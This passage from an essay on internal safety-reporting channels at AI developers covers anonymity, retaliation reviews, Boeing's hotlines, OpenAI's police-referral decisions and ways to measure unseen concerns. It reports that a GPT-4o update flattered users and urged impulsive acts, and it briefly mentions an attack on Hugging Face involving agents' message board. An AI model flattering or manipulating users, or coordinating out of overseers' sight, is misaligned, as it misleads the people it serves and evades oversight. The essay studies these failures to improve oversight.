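Mao and DeAndrea's results suggest that people should be able to post without verifying who they are. If they have to enter a company password first, many will doubt that their posts are anonymous, despite any assurance on the page.

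Anonymous authors also give up the protection that witnesses provide. If the engineer posts anonymously in March and loses a promotion in June, nobody can connect the two. The tool can partly solve this by giving the author a private code for each post, which the author can later show an investigator as proof of authorship. The author would still have to prove that the manager knew or guessed who wrote the post.

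When several people sign a post together, readers still know who saw the problem, and no one bears the risk of speaking up alone. Joint posts work better when the signatories report to different managers, because no single manager can then give all of them poor reviews. Each person should add a line on what they saw for themselves, so that readers can tell how many of them observed the problem firsthand. Listing the names alphabetically also helps, because readers tend to assume that the first person listed is the ringleader.

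If only two people know a fact, a joint post about it can have at most two signatories. A company determined to punish a group can still do so, or can single out whoever wrote the first draft. Punishing a larger group is harder because the company has to replace more people and explain itself to more of their friends.

### Thanking someone who was wrong

Most companies find it easy to thank an employee who has caught a real fault. Staff learn more from what happens to someone who stopped the work for nothing. After the check on the sandbox, the head of research could write:

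> The request on March 2 had a harmless explanation. Nobody could have known that from the log, and I would have stopped the sandbox too. The check took a day and showed us a firewall rule we needed to reverse. Please keep sending us logs like this one.

A leader who publicly thanks an engineer for raising a doubt shows other engineers that a 10% doubt is worth spending a day on. The leader should ask the engineer before naming them, because some people would rather everyone forgot the matter. The leader should also thank them for a specific decision that was reasonable at the time.

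Staff know that thanking people for speaking up is easy. thezvi argues that OpenAI would have to send signals that require a sacrifice, or are otherwise credible, to show that speaking up won't hurt someone's career. Promoting a critic who deserved it would be one such signal. Colleagues would need a year or more to see a pattern, and one badly handled dismissal could quickly undo that progress.

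### Having outsiders review a dismissal

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy forbids retaliation, but a ban does little if the people accused of retaliating also decide whether it happened. Before a company dismisses someone who has recently raised a safety doubt, people outside that person's reporting line should review the case. A board member who had no part in the disputed work could do this with an outside employment lawyer. If the employee might destroy evidence or leak more, the company can suspend their access during the review.

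The reviewers should ask to see the rule, the date on which staff received it and the evidence that this employee broke it. Then they should find out what happened to others who did the same thing. If eight people used Signal with outside researchers and only the two loudest critics lost their jobs, the company needs to explain why it treated them differently. If it dismissed all eight, including some who had never criticised anything, retaliation is much less likely. At a small company there may be nobody to compare with, and the reviewers will have to rely on managers' messages about the decision.

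The employee should get the reasons in writing and a chance to answer them before the decision. Korbak said that OpenAI put nothing in writing, and Balesni publicly invited the company to write to the three of them directly with any specific concerns. OpenAI said it generally keeps individual employment matters private, which is a fair reason to withhold the details from newspapers but not from the employee.

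Colleagues will usually learn less than they want to, because privacy law and security limit what a company can publish. The reviewers can still tell all staff which rule was involved, whether it was in force at the time, and whether they found that the employee's criticism had played any part. They should sign this statement themselves. Some staff will distrust it because the company chose and paid the reviewers. Letting employees nominate one of the reviewers would partly address that concern.

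## Choosing the channel and checking that it works

An engineer who finds something odd in a log has to decide where to report it, usually within a few minutes and without legal advice. Having an open forum, a hotline, a restricted channel and a compliance process may make this decision harder, because staff who can't tell the channels apart may not use any of them.

### Boeing's reporting channels

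In March 2023, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, convened a panel of experts to review safety at the aircraft maker Boeing, as a 2020 law required. The panel drew on more than 4,000 pages of company documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews. The resulting report, *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, published in February 2024, concluded that employees didn't understand which of Boeing's reporting systems to use, or when. Boeing preferred them to use Speak Up, a program it had set up in 2019, but interviewees doubted that it kept them anonymous and would rather tell their managers than use any of the systems.

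A manager can often fix a problem faster than a hotline can. But the panel could not verify that Boeing systematically recorded and resolved concerns raised with managers, and those concerns didn't consistently reach the company's safety management system. Employees who filed reports didn't always learn the outcome. Some hesitated to report because a manager who decided their pay and promotion might also investigate the report. The panel relied mostly on interviews, so its findings don't show how many employees were confused.

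The review panel recommended that Boeing explain when to use each reporting system, record and track concerns that staff raise informally with their managers, keep people who report concerns up to date, and make investigations more independent. The panel gave Boeing six months to draw up an action plan, which FAA Administrator Mike Whitaker cut to 90 days, according to Senator Cantwell's office. In September 2024 the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone. It said on its page *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) that it was tracking the completion of each one.

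A company can test whether staff know where to raise concerns by describing three problems to 30 randomly chosen employees and asking where they would take each one. An AI developer could do this in an afternoon. The test would reveal more than confirming that instructions were issued. For example, a regulator can mark a recommendation as complete once Boeing has issued new instructions, but a mechanic on a night shift may still not know what to do.

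A company can also make it harmless to choose the wrong channel. OpenAI lists seven recipients for a report of misconduct, from the employee's manager to its security investigators, and promises that any recipient who can't resolve the report will pass it to someone who can. Staff who have doubts about safety need the same promise.

### Six questions to ask in order

An employee can sort most doubts by asking these questions:

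1. Is harm imminent? If something dangerous is still running, stop it or phone the people on call, and write it up afterwards.
2. Would telling everyone do damage? If the details would help an attacker or expose private data, give them to a restricted group and tell other staff only that the problem exists.
3. Does the doubt accuse a person? Use the formal route, whether that person is a colleague or a customer. If the accusation is false, nobody can make 3,000 readers forget it.
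4. Could other people hold missing pieces? Ask in the open forum.
5. Is there a decision with an owner and a date? Write to the owner by name and say when you need an answer.
6. Do you need protection? Consider an anonymous report, a joint post, or a recipient outside your own chain of command.

The first three questions come early because each can rule out a general thread, and nobody can take back a post that people have read. A private report can still be posted later. If the answers to questions 4 and 5 are both yes, as they often are, the employee should post and write to the owner on the same day.

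Protection comes last because it usually affects how someone speaks more than where. But the employee has to decide on it before sending anything, since they can't become anonymous afterwards. Anonymity also makes a report less persuasive. University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010) describes research on audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's accounts. Members found anonymous allegations less credible and often chose not to investigate them, even when the allegations were very serious. They devoted significant resources to identical allegations from named people. Anonymity may weaken an engineer's log less than a claim about accounting, because the recipient can open the log and check it. An anonymous reporter should therefore say exactly where the evidence is.

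Employees who need a small group should create it in a tool the company has approved. OpenAI's examples of misconduct include creating or using alternative communication channels without authorisation, so someone who raises a sensitive doubt in a private app could get into trouble even if they meant to be careful.

The table applies the questions to seven common kinds of doubt. The time limits are suggestions.

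| Doubt | First channel | Second channel | When to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vague unease about how a model behaves | Open forum, with a few example conversations | The decision owner for the launch | Another tester notices the same thing, or the launch is a week away and nobody has designed a test for it |
| An unexplained anomaly | Open forum, with the log lines | Formal route | Nobody has explained it by the end of the next working day, or a second sign turns up |
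| A disputed test method | Open forum, in a document where the test's designer can reply | Formal route, with a reviewer from another team | Both sides are repeating themselves, or someone is about to rely on the result |
| A live security hole | The on-call security team, by phone | The most senior person who can switch the system off | Nobody has confirmed within 15 minutes that they are working on it |
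| A breach of a safety commitment | Formal route | A recipient with no part in the breach, such as a board member or regulator | The first recipient was involved, misses a promised date or closes the case without giving reasons |
| A launch that seems premature | The decision owner, in writing | Open forum, ideally as a joint post | The owner gives no reasons, or several colleagues privately agree with you |
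| Disagreement with company strategy | Open forum, or a question at a staff meeting | Formal route | The strategy would break a law or a published commitment |

An employee who takes a concern from a forum to a formal route usually keeps using the forum as well. They link the thread in the formal report and, unless the report accuses somebody, tell people in the thread that they have filed it.

An employee who suspects a breach should not report it first in the forum, even if a post would bring in useful facts, because the post could warn someone who might delete the evidence. Concerns about a premature launch should go first to the launch's owner, who may know of a safeguard that the employee doesn't. A manager who has just been challenged in public may also be less willing to listen.

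Formal escalation is poorly suited to disagreements about strategy. A reviewer can establish that a sandbox leaked or that a company broke a promise, but can't really establish that building more capable models is wrong. Employees who want to change the strategy need to persuade colleagues and leaders, which they can do better in an open forum.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model more *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

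OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update whose automated test results generally looked good before launch. The few users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users, also seemed to like it. But some of the experts who chat with each model before its release said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI decided that this was not enough reason to hold the update back, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

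*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in Khaleej Times, reports that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tested the new version and thought it was too eager to prolong conversations and praise users. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI, by contrast, wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if people named the problem on Slack but the test results recorded only that the model felt off. In that case, the decision-makers would have received a vaguer description of the problem than the one colleagues had already given.

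The forum was a sensible place to start because, before the launch, nobody was in immediate danger, raising the doubt did not mean accusing anyone, and an internal post would have done little harm. Other people also had relevant information. OpenAI already had researchers studying emotional reliance and *mirroring*, a model's tendency to reflect the user, but their work was not yet part of the launch checks. Someone also knew that the update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training signal. OpenAI now thinks that the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check, and that ratings can favour agreeable answers.

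A different channel would probably not have stopped the launch, because the people deciding on it knew about the testers' unease and gave it too little weight. Their difficulty is understandable. The AI newsletter Interconnects notes that it can be hard to work out what is wrong with an odd model, and that relying on qualitative judgements feels risky.

They could have asked how likely each result would be if the model were sycophantic. As an invented example, suppose one update in ten is seriously sycophantic, and testers sense something wrong with 60% of those updates and 15% of the others. Their unease then multiplies the odds of serious sycophancy by four, from 1:9 to 4:9, raising the probability from 10% to about 31%. Suppose also that users like 90% of the sycophantic updates and 80% of the others, because people enjoy praise. A good A/B result then multiplies the odds by 1.125, raising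 the probability to about 33%. User approval is poor evidence that a model isn't flattering users.

Testers can also make a vague unease much easier to act on:

> I described a bad business plan to each version in 20 conversations. The new version praised the plan in 14 of them, and the current version praised it in 3. Is anyone measuring this, and who decides whether we launch on Thursday?

This would take perhaps a day. A colleague can repeat the test, and the decision owner will have a number to compare with the A/B results.

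After the rollback, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch checks and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to publish the known limitations of small updates as well as big ones.

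Testers who have a bad feeling about a model now have a stated place in the decision, which is an improvement. Still, OpenAI wrote these promises itself within a week of the rollback. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the older version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and the company reintroduced a warmer tone that October. Warmth isn't the same as sycophancy, so the change in tone doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise. The best evidence that it kept the promise would be a launch it delayed because testers were uneasy, even though the scores looked fine.

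### Whether to tell the police about a user

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the conversations, and some urged senior managers to alert the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. Financial Express' *The chatbot killer* adds that others questioned whether the case met the standard for involving the police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't report it. Police say that on February 10, 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school.

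A general thread was the wrong place to decide what to do. The danger might have been imminent, and the doubt was about an identifiable person who might have been innocent. Posting the conversations would also have let thousands of employees read them.

Those employees probably couldn't have added much either, because the missing information was outside the company. Police had visited the user's home several times over mental health concerns, and at one point someone had temporarily removed firearms from it. Only OpenAI's reviewers had the conversations and only the police had this history, which is an argument for contacting the police earlier, although nobody can know whether a call would have prevented the attack.

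OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes a formal escalation route. Automated systems flag a conversation, and trained reviewers with limited access to user data read it in context. They pass the more serious cases to investigators, who assess the risk using structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

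A route like this keeps the details private and gets a case to someone who can act, but trained reviewers can still disagree. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reported that in 2025 the company found no credible or imminent planning. If someone describes shootings without naming a target or a date, one reviewer might find them credible while another decides that nothing is imminent.

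OpenAI has since changed its criteria for police referrals to account for users who don't discuss the target, means or timing of planned violence. In a February 2026 letter to Canada's AI minister, the company said it would refer the same account to police if it discovered the account today, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.

Staff could have discussed that change openly before the attack. A company can restrict the details of a case to a few trained people and still ask all employees about the rule applied to it. Asking whether a threat needs a date to count as imminent reveals nobody's conversations, and employees with experience of crisis lines or emergency medicine might have useful answers.

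People also disagree about who made the decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on 30 complaints that people present at the school filed on September 2. The plaintiffs allege that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overrode the investigators' recommendation to tell the police. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision. Kwon said the investigators report to him and that public relations played no role.

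British Columbia sued later that month, alleging that Sam Altman and other leaders had overruled safety staff. The province cites whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police, but his apology doesn't establish whether leaders overruled safety staff.

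A good record of each urgent decision would do much to settle disputes about it. The company should write down who decided, when, on what evidence and against which standard, and let anyone who disagreed add their reasons. If trained reviewers disagree, the case should go the same day to a named person with no responsibility for publicity.

Reviewers also need to know what they may do if that person says no. In its January 2026 policy, OpenAI tells staff they can report concerns to outside authorities, including law enforcement, without notifying the company first. The policy doesn't specify whether this permission covers a user's private conversations. A reviewer who thinks someone is about to die shouldn't have to research privacy law before calling the authorities.

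Too many referrals would also do harm, by sending police to the homes of people who were writing fiction or venting. OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that it gave no breakdown. To judge the route, we would need to know how many referrals turned out to be justified, how often reviewers disagreed and how long each decision took.

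### Timing the replies

A company should measure how long an employee who raises a safety doubt waits for a first reply and how long they wait for a decision. A first reply should come from a person who addresses the question, so an emoji or an AI agent's guess doesn't count. If the company measures only first replies, it may respond quickly but leave doubts unresolved.

Leaving out open cases can distort the figures for response times. Suppose staff raise 20 doubts in a quarter. Twelve get a decision, after 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 12, 14, 18 and 25 days, and the other eight have been open for more than 25 days. The median for the closed cases is 6.5 days. The median for all 20 is 16 days, halfway between the tenth and eleventh quickest. In this example, a company that reports only closed cases will look more than twice as fast as it is, and it could improve its figures by never closing the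 difficult ones.

The company should also count how many doubts got an answer before the decision they were about, because even a quick answer after three days is useless if the launch was on the second day.

The next measure is the share of threads with a recorded outcome. If 60 threads raised a safety doubt more than a month ago and 45 have an outcome, the share is 75%. Anyone under pressure to raise that number can write "reviewed, no action" under the other 15. To guard against this, someone from another team can read ten closed threads a month and ask the people who started them whether the outcome answered their question.

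OpenAI says it may contact the people involved in certain misconduct investigations, including those into retaliation, 30 to 45 days afterward to see whether they need support or have suffered retaliation. A company could usefully do the same for everyone who raises a serious safety doubt.

### Sending trial concerns

These figures count only the concerns that got through. They leave out an employee who calls a disconnected hotline, so somebody has to try each route as an employee would.

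Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, tested corporate hotlines by making four different inquiries about alleged misconduct. In an earlier version of the study, *The Difficulty of Being Good*, he reported contacting nearly 250 firms. One-fifth of them had an obstacle to reporting, such as a dead phone line, an e-mail address that bounced or directions to the wrong website. Once a report got through, most firms responded in good time, and Soltes concluded that people exaggerate how routinely firms ignore allegations. This suggests that an AI developer should start by checking that its phone numbers and links work.

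One test call will find a dead phone line, because it fails every time. Human lapses take longer to detect because they happen only some of the time. If a triager misses one serious post in five, they still have a 33% chance of catching all of five independent test posts, and an 11% chance of catching all of ten.

A company can also run trials of the channel using the old posts with which it tests its triagers, changing the dates and server names. It can then check whether anyone replies and whether the reviewer reaches the right answer. Some trials should be anonymous, some should arrive on a weekend, and some should go to the wrong recipient to see whether that person passes them on. One senior person outside the team should know about each trial and end it before anyone stops real work because of it.

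Trials in the open forum need more care than trials of the formal route. A fake alarm in the forum may waste the time of hundreds of people, and staff who see too many will assume that the next real one is a drill. Two a year is probably enough, each explained in the thread on the same day. The formal route has few readers, so the company could test it every month. Staff should know that the company runs trials and should see the results.

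### Estimating how many doubts nobody sees

Some doubts never reach either channel. A company can gauge the total number of doubts with the *Lincoln–Petersen estimate*, which ecologists use to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then take a second catch and see how many of those fish have marks. The company's two channels serve as the two catches, and doubts raised in both correspond to the marked fish in the second catch.

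Suppose that in a year employees raise 60 concerns in the forum and 20 through the formal route, and that eight concerns appear in both. The estimate is

*N* = (60 × 20) / 8 = 150.

Eight of the 20 formal concerns, or 40%, also appeared in the forum. If those 20 are typical, the forum catches 40% of all concerns, so the 60 raised there are 40% of a total of 150. The company has seen 60 + 20 − 8 = 72 different concerns, so about 78 reached neither channel.

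The method assumes that a concern in one channel is no more likely than any other to appear in the second. In practice, someone confident enough to post is probably also more willing to file a report. Suppose the truth looks like this:

| | Concerns they have | Raised in the forum | Raised formally | Raised in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outspoken staff | 50 | 30 | 10 | 6 |
| Quiet staff | 150 | 30 | 10 | 2 |
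| Total | 200 | 60 | 20 | 8 |

The company again sees 60 concerns in the forum, 20 in the second source and 8 in both, so it estimates a total of 150. There are actually 200, and 128 of them appear in neither. The estimate is too low because outspoken staff account for six of the eight overlaps, which makes the forum appear to catch 40% of everyone's concerns when it catches only 20% of those of quiet staff. Applying the formula to each group separately gives the correct totals of 50 concerns for outspoken staff and 150 for quiet staff. A company can't sort people by how outspoken they are, but it can try separate estimates by seniority or office if it has enough concerns in each group.

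Triage can also inflate the overlap. If the triager, rather than an employee, moved three of the eight shared concerns from the forum to the formal route, the company should leave those three out of both the formal count and the overlap. The estimate then becomes 60 × 17 / 5 = 204.

The estimate can also be too high. If employees think that filing a report makes a post unnecessary, the overlap will shrink and the estimate will rise. Small numbers also make the estimate unstable, since an overlap of six would give 200 and an overlap of ten would give 120. It is better for prompting questions than for setting targets, and many of the unseen doubts may be hunches that a colleague resolved informally. A company can compare the estimate with an anonymous survey that asks staff whether they had a safety doubt last year that they told nobody about.

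### Asking who knew

After every serious incident, reviewers should ask who knew something beforehand and where they said it. For the attack on Hugging Face, the answer includes the scattered sightings of the agents' message board and the warning about monitoring that two employees gave executives. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, DT Next's reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the employees e-mailed the warning and that, by their account, OpenAI added no security protocols in response. A spokesperson said that the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them.

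If the employees' account is right, a busier forum might not have helped, because the warning had already reached people with authority. A formal route could at least have made the executives record their reasons for carrying on. Other answers point to different repairs:

| What the reviewers find | What probably failed | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knew | Monitoring | Logs, alerts and tests |
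| Someone knew and told no one | Trust, or each person's sense that it was their job | Protection, response times or a named owner, depending on the reason they give |
| Someone said it where no decision owner would see it | Triage | The rules for handing threads over |
| The decision owner heard it and carried on | Judgement, or the rule for stopping | The threshold, and the duty to give reasons |

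People will answer honestly only if it is safe to admit that they knew about the risk. The company should promise not to discipline anyone for having stayed silent. It should invite employees to describe private chats and corridor conversations, but it should not search their phones.

Reviewers also know what happened afterward, which makes the missed warning look more obvious than it was. They should look for other posts from the same weeks that seemed equally worrying. If 39 others proved harmless, the triager who passed over the real warning may not have been careless, and the company needs a quicker way to check all 40.
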